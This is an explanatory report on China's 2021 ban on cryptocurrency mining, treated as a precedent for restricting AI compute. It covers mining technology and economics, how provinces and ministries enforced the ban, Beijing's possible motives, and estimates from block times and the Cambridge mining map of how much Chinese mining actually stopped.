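# China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for restricting computing power

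## What is bitcoin mining, and why was so much of it in China?

In May and June 2021 the Chinese government ordered an end to cryptocurrency mining, the computing work that maintains the ledgers of bitcoin and similar digital currencies. China then had more of this industry than any other country. By July the standard estimate put its share of bitcoin mining at zero. Owners shipped many of their machines abroad, and some mining later resumed in China despite the ban. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) estimates from provincial electricity statistics that the ban cut consumption in the four main mining provinces by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, equivalent to 6.4 gigawatts of equipment running continuously. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a study of the data centre industry, gives a rougher estimate of 5 gigawatts for Chinese mining at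 its height, more than a tenth of what all the world's data centres drew when the study was written.

People who think about limits on artificial intelligence cite China's ban because a government tried to switch off gigawatts of privately owned computing at short notice. Some proposed AI agreements would restrict compute, meaning the chips available for a task and the electricity that runs them. Such a limit is of little use if nobody can find the computers whose owners ignore it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests looking for odd patterns in energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections and infrared satellite images. Most of these methods are still only proposals. Several countries, including Iran and Russia, have already restricted mining, and George and colleagues judge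 China's ban to be by far the most consequential case.

### Proof of work

Bitcoin records payments without a bank. Thousands of computers hold copies of one ledger, and they must agree on which transactions come next, or a user could spend the same coin twice. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008), the pseudonymous paper that introduced the currency, solved this by making additions to the ledger require substantial computation. Under this scheme, called proof of work, computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions and collects a reward.

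*The Looming Threat of China* (Kaiser, Jurado and Ledger, 2018) describes how bitcoin mining works. A miner gathers pending transactions, checks that they are valid and packs them into a block, along with a timestamp, a fingerprint of the previous block and a number called the nonce, which the miner can set freely. The miner then puts the block twice through a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a number of fixed length (here 256 binary digits) and gives an unpredictably different number if the input changes at all. The block is valid only if the result falls below a target. There is no known shortcut to a nonce that works, so the miner tries one after another. The first miner to find one broadcasts the block, and everyone starts on the next. Because each block contains the previous block's fingerprint, anyone altering an old entry would have to redo the work for that block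 and every later one, as Nakamoto pointed out.

The arithmetic is short. If the target is T, a single attempt succeeds with a probability of about T/2²⁵⁶, and a network that makes H attempts a second needs on average 2²⁵⁶/(T × H) seconds to find a block. Bitcoin's software resets T every 2,016 blocks, roughly every two weeks, to pull that average back to ten minutes. Extra machines therefore produce no extra bitcoins over the long run. They only change who gets them: a miner who makes 1% of the attempts can expect 1% of the rewards. In the spring of 2021 the reward was 6.25 bitcoins a block, or about 900 a day. At the price of $64,870 that Dialogue Earth's *‘Great mining migration’* gives for 14 April, miners worldwide were sharing some $58 million a day before fees. (The reward has since halved to 3.125 bitcoins. Fees added around 15% of miners' earnings in 2024, according to EPRI, an American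 electricity research institute.)

Finding a valid block takes a lot of computing, but anyone can check one in an instant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes mining as the most prominent case in which an outsider can confirm almost with certainty, from the output alone, that the computing took place. However, a block contains no record of where the computer was.

The hash rate, the usual measure of mining capacity, is the number of attempts per second. Nobody measures it directly, so analysts estimate it from the target and the pace at which blocks appear. They express it in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion attempts. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* reported that the network averaged nearly 1,100 EH/s in late October 2026.

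The electricity needed for a given hash rate depends on how efficient the machines are. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), based on a survey of 49 mining firms that together made up nearly half the network, estimated that machines used 28.2 joules per trillion attempts in June 2024. At that rate, one EH/s takes about 28 megawatts; the older machines of 2021 needed more. The same report estimated that the whole network used 138 terawatt-hours a year. Preliminary Cambridge work, described in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, puts the annual rate at about 190 terawatt-hours for December 2025, equivalent to a constant draw of nearly 22 gigawatts.

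### Chips and pools

Bitcoin miners use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that compute bitcoin's hash function very fast but can do nothing else useful, so AI laboratories cannot use them. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had a different puzzle, which its designers meant for graphics processors (GPUs), the general-purpose parallel chips that also train AI models. Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022, when the currency switched to proof of stake, a scheme in which holders pledge coins as collateral for the right to validate transactions. This requires hardly any computing. China's ban covered both sorts of mining, but nearly all the geographical evidence concerns bitcoin. There is no comparable map of Ethereum's miners, even though their GPUs are the closer parallel to AI.

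A single machine making 200 trillion attempts a second, in a network of 1,100 EH/s, would find a block about once a century. Miners therefore join mining pools, services that combine their work and share out the rewards. To divide the money fairly, a pool needs to measure how much work each member does. Kaiser and colleagues explain that members send in their near misses, blocks whose hash comes close to the target without meeting it. Near misses turn up often, and in proportion to the number of attempts, so the pool's manager can measure each member's work by counting them. Because members send these over the internet, the pool also sees the address each miner connects from. Such records are the basis of the Cambridge mining map, the estimate of hash rate by country that most accounts of the ban rely on.

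Where a mining pool is managed is a poor guide to where its miners are. Kaiser and colleagues found that the share of bitcoin's hash rate held by pools with managers in China rose from 42% in January 2015 to 77% three years later, but they warned that miners anywhere in the world could be contributing to those pools. George and colleagues nevertheless cite the 77% as the share of mining that took place in China, which nobody had measured at the time.

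### Why miners follow cheap electricity

A bitcoin sells for the same price wherever it is mined, and delivering it requires no port, road or nearby customer. Mining machines also cost about the same everywhere, apart from shipping and tariffs, so the main difference between locations is the price of electricity. The firms in the Cambridge survey paid a median of $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity, which made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs. At that price, a mine that draws 10 megawatts around the clock spends about $3.9 million a year on power. A rival paying $65 spends $5.7 million to mine the same number of bitcoins. As miners with cheap power add machines, the network's difficulty rises, and the rival eventually has to move or close.

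EPRI notes that electricity prices vary widely by hour and season as well as by place, and mines are unusually well suited to exploiting that because they can shut down when power is expensive. A shutdown loses the mine's owner some income but doesn't disrupt the rest of the network, whereas a power cut at a bank's data centre stops payments. The firms in the Cambridge survey reported cutting their consumption by 888 gigawatt-hours in this way during 2023.

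It also makes mines cheap to build. Pilz and Heim put the cost of an ordinary data centre, without the computers, at $5 million to $15 million per megawatt. Much of that depends on how much the owner spends on reliability and security measures such as backup batteries, diesel generators, spare cooling, fences and guards. Industry experts told them that a mine could cost as little as $500,000 per megawatt. A mine is little more than a shed with fans and a power line, and most of its value is in the rigs, which can be moved by truck. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of rigs crossing the Chinese border after the ban.

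Mining also has no real minimum size. A miner interviewed for Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* still had just over 20 machines running across five rural sites. A rig draws around three kilowatts, about as much as a powerful kettle, so each site's electricity use could pass for that of a small workshop.

### The Chinese industry before 2021

China offered miners cheap power, cheap land and proximity to the manufacturers of mining hardware. Kaiser and colleagues cite an estimate from early 2018 that the electricity needed to mine one bitcoin cost two-thirds as much in China as in the United States. Provincial governments added tax incentives and discounts on energy and land. Bitmain, a Beijing company, claimed to have made 70% of the mining chips in use worldwide in 2017. The hardware business has remained concentrated. The Cambridge survey puts Bitmain's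 market share at 82% and the combined share of Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, all founded in China, at over 99%. New machines reached Chinese mines first and with the lowest shipping costs.

About 90% of Chinese mining took place in four provinces with surplus energy: Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia in the north, which rely mainly on coal, and Sichuan and Yunnan in the south-west, which have large dams. In the rainy season the dams can generate more power than the region needs, and Dialogue Earth describes mines that connected directly to hydropower stations to use the surplus. Miners planned their year around this. Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that Sichuan's share of Chinese hash rate rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 wet season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. These figures don't track individual machines, so some of the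 change may come from rigs that sat idle in Sichuan through the dry months. Even so, a good part of the industry evidently knew how to dismantle a mine, move it across the country and restart it before the wet season ended. Doing this every year left those miners well prepared to leave when the government ordered them to stop.

China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. Rauchs put it at 75.5% of the world's hash rate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, the month before the ban. Over the same period, the United States rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan from 1.4% to 8.2%. These figures are imprecise because the data came from four pools with about 37% of the network, but the decline is hard to doubt. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), which uses the Cambridge map with later data, gives China 43.98% for April 2021.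 Dialogue Earth and others wrote in 2021 that China had two-thirds of world mining before the crackdown, which fits 2020 much better than the spring of 2021.

Total mining power was growing all this time, so China's falling share doesn't show that machines were leaving the country. Investors may have installed the new ones elsewhere. The falling share still matters for judging the ban, because mining was already spreading to other countries and some of the later growth in Texas or Kazakhstan would presumably have happened anyway.

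### Who carries out policy in China

The central government sets an aim, often briefly. Ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, turn it into instructions, and provinces, cities and state-owned grid companies then have to find the offenders and cut them off. These bodies have their own interests. A poor county with a dam can gain rent, taxes and a buyer for power that might otherwise go to waste, while a province struggling to meet its energy targets has reason to want mines gone. In March 2021, before Beijing acted, Inner Mongolia announced that it would phase out mining after missing its 2020 target. An earlier attempt shows how central instructions can lose force as they pass to local officials. In early 2018, according to Kaiser and colleagues, the central bank told local regulators to end preferential treatment for miners, and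 soon afterwards the instruction was to shrink the industry through rules on power, land, tax and the environment. More than a year later, China still had three-quarters of the world's bitcoin mining. The central government had "discouraged crypto mining for years", Fortune (2021) reported in May 2021, but with little effect. When the NDRC took charge that year, it asked local officials to investigate abnormal power use, call in loans and withdraw tax breaks, Fortune (2021) reported in September. Apart from calling in loans, these measures were similar to those of 2018.

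## What did Beijing order in 2021, and who carried it out?

China banned cryptocurrency mining through government orders and never passed a law against it. The central government's first order, on 21 May 2021, was a single clause in a statement about financial risk. Provinces carried it out by closing mines over the following month. Ministries published detailed national rules on 24 September, long after the big mines had shut.

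### Before May 2021

Until 2021, Beijing focused on restricting cryptocurrency trading and put much less effort into mining. In 2017 it banned exchanges and the sale of new tokens to raise money, which left those below the central government unsure whether mining was allowed. That November, a state-owned power company in Sichuan issued an "emergency notice" that called bitcoin mining illegal and told generators to stop supplying it. After the notice spread online, an executive said the company had misworded it, according to Caixin's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017). Yicai Global's *'Boot Bitcoin Miners,' Beijing Bids Local Bureaus, Cites Electric Use* describes a central government memo from early 2018 that asked local offices to arrange the miners' "orderly retreat" and report by the tenth of every month, but set no deadline for the miners to leave.

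The NDRC came close to banning mining nationwide in April 2019. It drafted a new edition of its catalogue of industries to encourage, restrict or eliminate, and put mining in the last group. Under rules from 2005, nobody may invest in an industry on the elimination list, and banks must stop lending to it and recover existing loans. The final version of the catalogue left mining out, according to Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining’s Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021).

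Inner Mongolia then acted before Beijing did. In August 2020 it began withdrawing discounted electricity from 21 mining farms, including some belonging to Bitmain and the state-owned phone company China Telecom, as The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020) reported. On 25 February 2021 the region's planners published a draft that would close every cryptocurrency mine there by the end of April, and three departments issued the final version on 9 March.

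That notice was about energy targets, and cryptocurrency mining was only one item in it. Beijing gives provinces "dual control" targets, which limit both their total energy use and their energy use per unit of economic output. Inner Mongolia had to cut its energy use per unit of output by 3% in 2021. Crypto mines use a lot of power and employ few people, so closing them was a fairly painless way to help meet the target. The same draft stopped most approvals of new coke, steel and ferroalloy plants, which must have done more economic harm. Jiang Zhuoer, founder of the mining pool BTC.TOP, told Caixin that the effect on mining would be small because experienced miners preferred Xinjiang anyway.

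George and colleagues write that Inner Mongolia's draft left existing mines alone, but Caixin and China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021) report that it would close them. Some mines evidently stayed open past the April deadline, because the region was still drafting penalties for them in late May.

### One clause and five provinces

The 21 May statement came from the 51st meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Committee, a State Council body that Vice-Premier Liu He chaired. The committee promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour", as translated in the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. It announced no measures, and the newspaper noted that the wording stopped short of an outright ban. The meeting also dealt with credit risk and the financial business of internet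 platforms, according to the State Council.

Miners still took the clause seriously. Lau (2021), in *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown*, reported departures three days later. Liu's rank probably mattered more than the wording, since he was Xi Jinping's chief representative on economic matters. This was also the first time the State Council had singled out mining.

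Inner Mongolia responded on 25 May with eight draft measures that reached well beyond miners. They were open for comment until 1 June, according to Feng's *China bitcoin*. Telecoms and internet companies that mined would lose a business licence. Data centres that mined would lose preferential treatment and access to the regional power market, and industrial parks and private power plants that hid miners would face severe punishment. The planners also threatened to report officials who helped miners to anti-corruption investigators, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). A week before releasing the measures, the region had opened a platform where the public could report mines.

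Some of the orders that followed were narrower than the headlines suggested. Xinjiang was China's largest mining region, but the order reported there came from one prefecture, Changji, which told mines in its Zhundong area to stop by 2 p.m. on 9 June. Forkast's *Hashrate drops as Chinese crypto mining ban extended to more provinces* reported both that order and one from Qinghai's industry department, issued at about the same time, to close every mine in the province.

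Yunnan's order of 12 June was weaker still. CoinDesk and Forkast reported a ban based on a screenshot of a supposed government notice giving miners until the end of the month to close, then retracted their stories after deciding that the screenshot was fake. Barrett (2021), in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining—sort of*, explains that the province's energy bureau had actually ordered a clean-up of mines that bought electricity directly from power stations, bypassing the state grid. Such deals saved miners the grid's fees, so ending them cut into profits. It would also push the surviving mines onto the grid, where the authorities could later cut them off. George and colleagues write that Xinjiang, Sichuan, Inner Mongolia and Yunnan all issued strict orders to ban mining, which overstates at least Yunnan's order.

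### How Sichuan closed its mines

Many miners expected Sichuan to spare them, since mining with hydropower adds less to emissions. In early June, a representative of BTC.TOP told Forkast that the company was concentrating its Chinese operations in the province to use surplus hydropower in the wet season. On 18 June, the provincial planning commission and energy bureau ordered all mining to stop.

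Unlike the Yunnan forgery, this document was real. CoinDesk obtained and verified a copy, as did Ye and Feng of the South China Morning Post in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. That Friday, however, the energy bureau told Caixin that it was still checking whether the documents in circulation were authentic.

CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown* includes a full translation of Sichuan's order, which went to local governments and power companies. The provincial branch of State Grid, the state-owned utility, had already identified 26 suspected mines in 15 counties. Local governments had two days, until Sunday 20 June, to shut them with the utility's help, while the planning commission monitored the mines' electricity use and reported daily. Power companies had to search their own customer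 lists, cut off any miner they found "without any discount", and report by 25 June. Local governments had to search for further mines by the same date and could approve no new ones. The order gave no task to the police or the courts.

Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that most of the 26 projects had started operating between 2018 and 2021, after Beijing had asked local governments to ease miners out.

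The power went off on schedule, in the early hours of that Sunday, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cites Chinese media reports that every mine in the province had lost its supply. Nobody could have known that yet, because the search for unlisted mines had five more days to run. The city of Ya'an, where several of the mines stood, had promised the province only to root out bitcoin and Ethereum mining within a year. George and colleagues found that electricity consumption fell in the other three big mining provinces but not in Sichuan. They suggest that some Sichuan miners went underground, using power from small dams that regulators could not easily see.

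### What happened to the machines

Sichuan's order doesn't mention the mining rigs. Officials wanted the electricity cut off and left owners to decide what to do with their equipment. According to Caixin, MClouds announced in May that it would move to Kazakhstan, and Bideer announced that it would stop mining in China and relocate to Europe and North America.

Customs records also suggest that the state let mining machines leave the country. George and colleagues found that China's exports of mining equipment to the United States rose after the ban relative to exports of similar electronics. Those exports include new machines from factories, so the figures don't show how many came from closed mines. But a government determined to stop mining hardware from being used would hardly have let new or used machines through customs.

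Chinese courts likewise treated rigs as property. In October 2021, after the national rules had come out, a buyer in Sichuan paid 62,000 yuan (nearly $10,000) for three machines that turned out not to work. The court in Jingyan County ruled that the contract was void because mining harms the public interest, and ordered the buyer to return the rigs and the seller to refund the money. The Supreme People's Court later chose this as one of its ten model commercial cases for 2022. Some provincial rules, including Zhejiang's, did provide for confiscation, but there is no sign of a general seizure in the summer of 2021, and miners who lost access to Chinese electricity kept their chips.

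### The national notices

Two notices came out on 24 September. The NDRC and ten other bodies issued the one on mining, dated 3 September. The central bank and nine other bodies issued the second, dated 15 September, which dealt mainly with trading.

The NDRC banned new mines immediately and required existing ones to close on a timetable. For that reason, CoinDesk (2021) reported that the notice did not outlaw mining completely. The table lists the main instruments. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) and China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) also summarise them.

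| Instrument | What the NDRC required | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| New mines | No investment or construction, including under the name of a data centre | Investors, and officials who approve projects |
| Existing mines | Closure within a set period | Miners |
| Electricity supply | No power from generators, small hydropower stations in particular, through the grid or a private line; no access to the power market | Miners and power companies |
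| Electricity price | A surcharge of at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour until closure | Miners |
| Finance and tax | No new loans and recovery of old ones; no subsidies or tax breaks | Miners, banks and local governments |
| Pledges | Signed promises from data centres not to mine | Data centre operators |
| Assessment | Preventing new mines counts towards a local government's energy-saving grade | Officials |

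The minimum surcharge of 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour came to about $46 per megawatt-hour at the exchange rate of the time, as much as the firms in the later Cambridge survey paid for their electricity altogether. It would have cut into miners' profits but wouldn't have closed every mine. Miners worldwide were taking in some $58 million a day in April 2021, and Cambridge had put their annual consumption at 129 terawatt-hours a few weeks earlier, so each megawatt-hour brought in around $165. Provinces could set higher surcharges, though. Inner Mongolia chose 1 yuan, or about $155, and Sichuan chose 2 yuan, or roughly $310. No miner could pay Sichuan's surcharge and make money, even on Cambridge's later and lower estimate of consumption, which raises the income to about $240 per megawatt-hour.

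The clause on assessment was aimed at counties that profited from mines and so had little reason to look hard for them. Under it, a new mine could count against a local government when its superiors graded its work on saving energy. The incentive was modest, because energy saving is one of many headings in such reviews and the clause, as Xinhua summarised it, covered new projects, not old ones that officials had failed to find. The threat of a corruption inquiry in Inner Mongolia's draft was more frightening.

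Under the notice, Beijing took over direction of the crackdown, but provinces still answered for the results, and cities and counties still carried out the closures. CoinDesk's description of the notice as transferring control from provinces and cities to central authorities is therefore only partly right. The NDRC also told officials to distinguish mining from blockchain, big data and cloud computing, industries that China wanted to grow.

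In October 2021 the NDRC announced that mining would go on the elimination list after all, two and a half years after first proposing it, according to Global Times' *China’s top economic planner to list cryptocurrency mining as abandoned industry* (2021). In November it warned state-owned companies to stop mining, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*, and pressed provinces and cities to investigate them. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) gave data centre operators until 25 June 2022 to sign a pledge not to take part in mining. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record.

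The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* mentions mining only once, where the bank and the internet regulator promise to keep improving the technology they use to track mining, trading and exchange. The notice still made business harder for miners, who earn bitcoins but pay their electricity bills in yuan, because it declared it illegal to run a business exchanging one for the other. It also barred banks from opening accounts or moving money for such businesses, and barred foreign exchanges from serving Chinese residents online.

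Neither notice is a statute. The NDRC's is an administrative document that ranks below laws and regulations, and it did not make ordinary mining a crime. It had force because certain bodies, mainly local governments, banks and power companies, had to obey it, and because judges cited it when they refused to enforce mining contracts.

### Why Beijing acted

The NDRC's notice gave as reasons that mining uses a lot of energy, causes high carbon emissions and contributes little to the economy. The State Council's committee had cited financial risk. Journalists have also suggested coal mine accidents and capital flight as motives. The evidence is much stronger for some of these motives than for others.

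Of the possible motives, energy targets are the best documented. Inner Mongolia's March 2021 notice mentions them in its title. On 3 June, George and colleagues note, the NDRC sent its most serious warning to nine provinces that were doing badly on their targets. Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan were among them, and authorities in all three acted against miners within nine days. The warnings gave those provinces their own reason to comply, but the timing doesn't prove that they caused the provincial orders, because the State Council's committee had called for a crackdown two weeks earlier.

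The claim that coal demand helped prompt the crackdown comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021) quotes a person who took part in high-level government meetings. This person said officials acted after concluding that cryptocurrency mining was driving up demand for coal in some regions, where producers had restarted idle pits without permission and deadly accidents had increased. An anonymous source also described a preliminary inquiry into an April accident that trapped 21 people in a Xinjiang coal mine. Investigators reportedly found that the pit had reopened without permission to help meet demand from cryptocurrency miners. The NDRC and the energy administration did not respond to Bloomberg, which acknowledged that cryptocurrency mining's effect on coal demand was hard to separate from that of the general economic recovery.

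George and colleagues later found that fossil-fuel generation in the four main mining provinces fell by an average of 5.5% after the ban. This supports the claim that cryptocurrency mining relied on coal power, but it does not show whether the accidents influenced the people who made the decision.

Financial risk was the oldest concern. The circumstances of the first order point to it, since the committee dealt with finance and bitcoin had reached a record price only the month before. On 21 June, the day after Sichuan's mines shut down, the central bank summoned several large banks and the payment company Alipay. The People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions* records that the bank told them to find cryptocurrency dealers' accounts and cut off their payments.

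The bank's warning also mentioned illegal transfers of assets across borders, which is the main official evidence for capital flight as a motive. Mining could get around China's limits on taking money out of the country, because a miner pays for electricity in yuan and receives an asset that sells for dollars abroad. The bank was warning about trading, however, and so was Caixin's *China Fortifies Its ‘Firewall’ Against Crypto* (2025), an opinion piece that named capital flight, money laundering and fraud as Beijing's targets four years later. Miller, in *China’s Bid to ‘Squash’ Bitcoin; Mining on the Move*, argued that the authorities' real worry was their lack of control over the crypto economy. That may well be right, but the same worry could explain almost any rule Beijing makes about money.

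The energy explanation fits Sichuan poorly. Its mines ran largely on hydropower, it was not among the nine provinces that received the NDRC's most serious warning, and it cut the mines off during the wet season, when it had surplus power. In its order, the province cited a meeting of the provincial government and one of the State Council's finance committee as grounds. Inner Mongolia had its own reasons for wanting its mines gone, but Sichuan had tolerated its mines for years and seems to have closed them mainly because Beijing told it to.

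## How much mining stopped in the summer of 2021?

Closure orders alone don't prove that mines closed, but outsiders can check how much Chinese mining stopped in the summer of 2021 by timing bitcoin's blocks, mapping the internet addresses that mining pools record, or looking for a drop in demand in provincial electricity statistics. Block times and address data together suggest that at least four-fifths of China's bitcoin mining, and probably more than nine-tenths, was off in July. The electricity statistics also show a large fall, though mining may not account for all of it. Cambridge researchers reported no mining in China in July and August, but that was wrong, most clearly for August.

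### Counting blocks

When miners switch off, the bitcoin network produces blocks more slowly until its software next resets the difficulty target. If half the machines stop, each block takes twice as long. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can work out the hash rate from the target and the time between blocks. Miners can't hide a shutdown from this calculation, but it measures the hash rate of the whole world, so it doesn't show where the missing machines were.

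The hash rate was typically around 180 EH/s in April and early May 2021, according to *The Week On-chain (Week 27, 2021)*, a newsletter from Glassnode, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency ledgers. On 28 June, Glassnode counted only 58 blocks instead of the expected 144. Within days, bitcoin's software cut the puzzle's difficulty by 27.94%, the largest cut in its history. *Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which also produces the Cambridge mining map, puts the low at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June. Both sources probably describe the same low, because the difficulty at the time was set for a network of about 143 EH/s, and 58/144 of that is about 57.5 EH/s.

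A single day's figure exaggerates the fall, because finding blocks takes luck. The usual random error is about the square root of the count, so a day that brought 58 blocks could easily have brought 50 or 66 from the same machines. Anyone who picks out the lowest day of the month is also likely to pick an unlucky one. K33's *23 minute blocks* gave a seven-day average of 91 EH/s at about the same time, and The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate has recovered by 50% since June crash* put the low for that average at around 90, in early July. By the middle of the month it was back to 100.1, according to Hashrate Index (2021). The one-month average fell from 166 EH/s in April to about 95 in July, as Bitcoin Magazine's *The Bitcoin Hashrate "V-Shape" Recovery* (2021) reported. The longer the averaging period, the smaller the fall:

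| Averaging period | Spring 2021 (EH/s) | Low (EH/s) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | about 180 | 57.47 | 68% |
| Seven days | about 180 | about 90 | 50% |
| One month | 166 | about 95 | 43% |

Bitcoin's price also fell by roughly half between April and early July, but that can't explain many of the missing machines. A megawatt-hour spent on mining had earned about $165 in April, and half of that would still have covered the electricity bill at most mines. Each remaining machine also earned more as others stopped. Glassnode calculated that miners still running in early July were almost as profitable as they had been in April.

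Ethereum's network also shrank. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* measures the fall from peak to trough at 51% for bitcoin and 26% for Ethereum, and cites an estimate that about a quarter of Ethereum mining was in China. Nobody mapped Ethereum's miners, so the close match between Ethereum's fall and China's estimated share is about the best available sign that the ban closed GPU mines as well as bitcoin mines.

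The network's hashrate recovered quickly. Its seven-day average reached 135 EH/s by 9 September, and on 21 December the network was running at 193.64 EH/s, which Cambridge considered an almost full return to the level before the ban. This does not show that Chinese mines had reopened. The Block pointed out that North American miners were receiving machines they had ordered the year before, and some Chinese machines had restarted abroad.

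### How Cambridge maps the miners

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses data from mining pools to divide the total by country, according to its *Methodology*. Each participating pool looks up the locations of its members' internet addresses, adds up the hash rate from each country, and sends Cambridge only the totals. The researchers compare these totals with public data, combine the pools by hand so that nobody can work out one pool's figures, and assume that the rest of the network is spread across countries in the same way.

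Four pools contributed data to Cambridge's mining map between May and August 2021: BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry. Together they had 34% of the network, and coverage has ranged from 32% to 38% since the map began. Most of the participating pools once had their headquarters in China, and Cambridge concedes that early versions of the map seemed to overstate China's share. But it notes that the pools ran servers around the world and that their low fees attracted many foreign miners. Provincial figures are even less reliable, because pools could choose whether to supply them.

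The method also depends on miners' IP addresses matching their locations. If a miner connects through a proxy (a server that relays traffic) or a virtual private network (VPN), the pool records that server's address instead. A mine in Sichuan can then appear to be in Germany or in another Chinese province. Some miners did this before the ban. One pool's records placed so much mining in Zhejiang, on the east coast, that Cambridge attributed the excess to proxies and spread it across China's other provinces.

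Miners normally have a financial reason not to hide their location behind a proxy. Routing traffic through a distant server adds delay, so a miner may keep working on a puzzle that someone else has already solved, or lose a reward to a rival whose block arrives first. Cambridge therefore thinks that proxies distort the map only moderately in ordinary times, but it makes an exception for sudden shocks that change how much risk miners will accept. A miner who fears having the power cut off has good reason to accept a slightly lower income to stay hidden.

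George and colleagues defend the map with two checks. First, they add up Cambridge's figures for all countries and find that the sum closely follows the network's total hash rate. This proves little, since Cambridge gets the country figures by applying its percentages to that same total. The second check is better because it compares two numbers that come from different evidence. Cambridge's estimate of Chinese capacity before the ban is close to the amount by which the whole network shrank afterwards.

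### The false zero

The table gives Cambridge's figures for China. The May figure comes from *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), a post on DSHR's Blog that quotes Cambridge, and the June share comes from CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). Each network total is a country's hash rate divided by its share, except the July total, which is the one-month average from Bitcoin Magazine.

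| Month | Network (EH/s) | China's share | China (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 | 44% | 70.9 |
| June 2021 | 120 | 34.3% | 41 |
| July 2021 | about 95 | 0% | 0 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 22.29% | 30.47 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 21.11% | 40 |

Cambridge at first largely accepted the zero as accurate. In *Geographic shift*, Rauchs (2021) reported in October that declared mining in mainland China had effectively stopped. He interpreted the 38% drop in the network's hash rate in June as a sign that Chinese miners had all shut down at once, and the partial rebound in July and August as a sign that some of their machines were running again overseas.

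The September figure undermined that account, because it showed China as the world's second-largest mining country again, one month after it had supposedly had no mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought such a sudden return was unlikely, because it takes time to find or build hidden sites for that much equipment. September's 30.47 EH/s would require about 300,000 machines if each made 100 trillion attempts a second. Cambridge concluded that a substantial number of miners had probably never left, but had kept running in secret behind foreign proxies and later grown confident enough to use Chinese ones. CoinDesk gave the same explanation, saying that miners lied about their location until they became less afraid of the crackdown.

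The network totals support Cambridge's reasoning. Between August and September the network grew by 16 EH/s while reported Chinese mining grew by 30, so the reported total for all other countries must have fallen by about 14. Some foreign mines may have closed, but mining was profitable and new machines were arriving every month, so it is more likely that much of the 14 EH/s had been in China all along under a foreign address. Rauchs had already questioned the August data, which gave Ireland 4.68% of the network and Germany 4.48%, about 11 EH/s between them. He knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country and suspected that miners elsewhere were connecting through them.

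*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* argues, by contrast, that pools are unlikely to have colluded with Chinese miners to hide their addresses, because the network's total hashrate fell by about as much as China's reported share. (The paper dates Cambridge's figures a month too early, so the 43.98% it gives for April is the figure for May.) But miners could have hidden their addresses without the pools' help by renting a proxy. The match between the two falls is also evidence about early July, when the network was near its low. It is weak evidence about August, by which time 26 EH/s of uncertain origin had come back.

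### How much could have kept running in July?

Together, the block times and the map give a rough ceiling on Chinese mining in July, however well the miners hid. In May the network averaged 161 EH/s, of which China had 70.9 and everyone else about 90. In July the network averaged about 95 EH/s. If miners outside China still produced 90, China had only 5 left, or 7% of its May capacity. The seven-day average of 100.1 EH/s from mid-July would leave China with 10, or 14%.

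This calculation assumes that mining outside China didn't shrink. It probably grew, since foreign miners were receiving new machines and had good reason to run them. Each extra EH/s abroad lowers the ceiling for China by the same amount. Iran was an exception, as its reported hash rate fell from between 7 and 8 EH/s in April to 3.75 in August, which could raise the ceiling by about 4 if nothing offset it.

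The estimate of China's share in May matters more, because it came from pools with only a third of the network's computing power. If the true share was 50%, China and the rest of the world each had 80 EH/s in May, so up to 15 EH/s, or 18% of China's earlier capacity, could still have been running there in July. If the true share was 38%, the rest of the world had more capacity in May than the whole network had in July, so the July total would include no Chinese mining.

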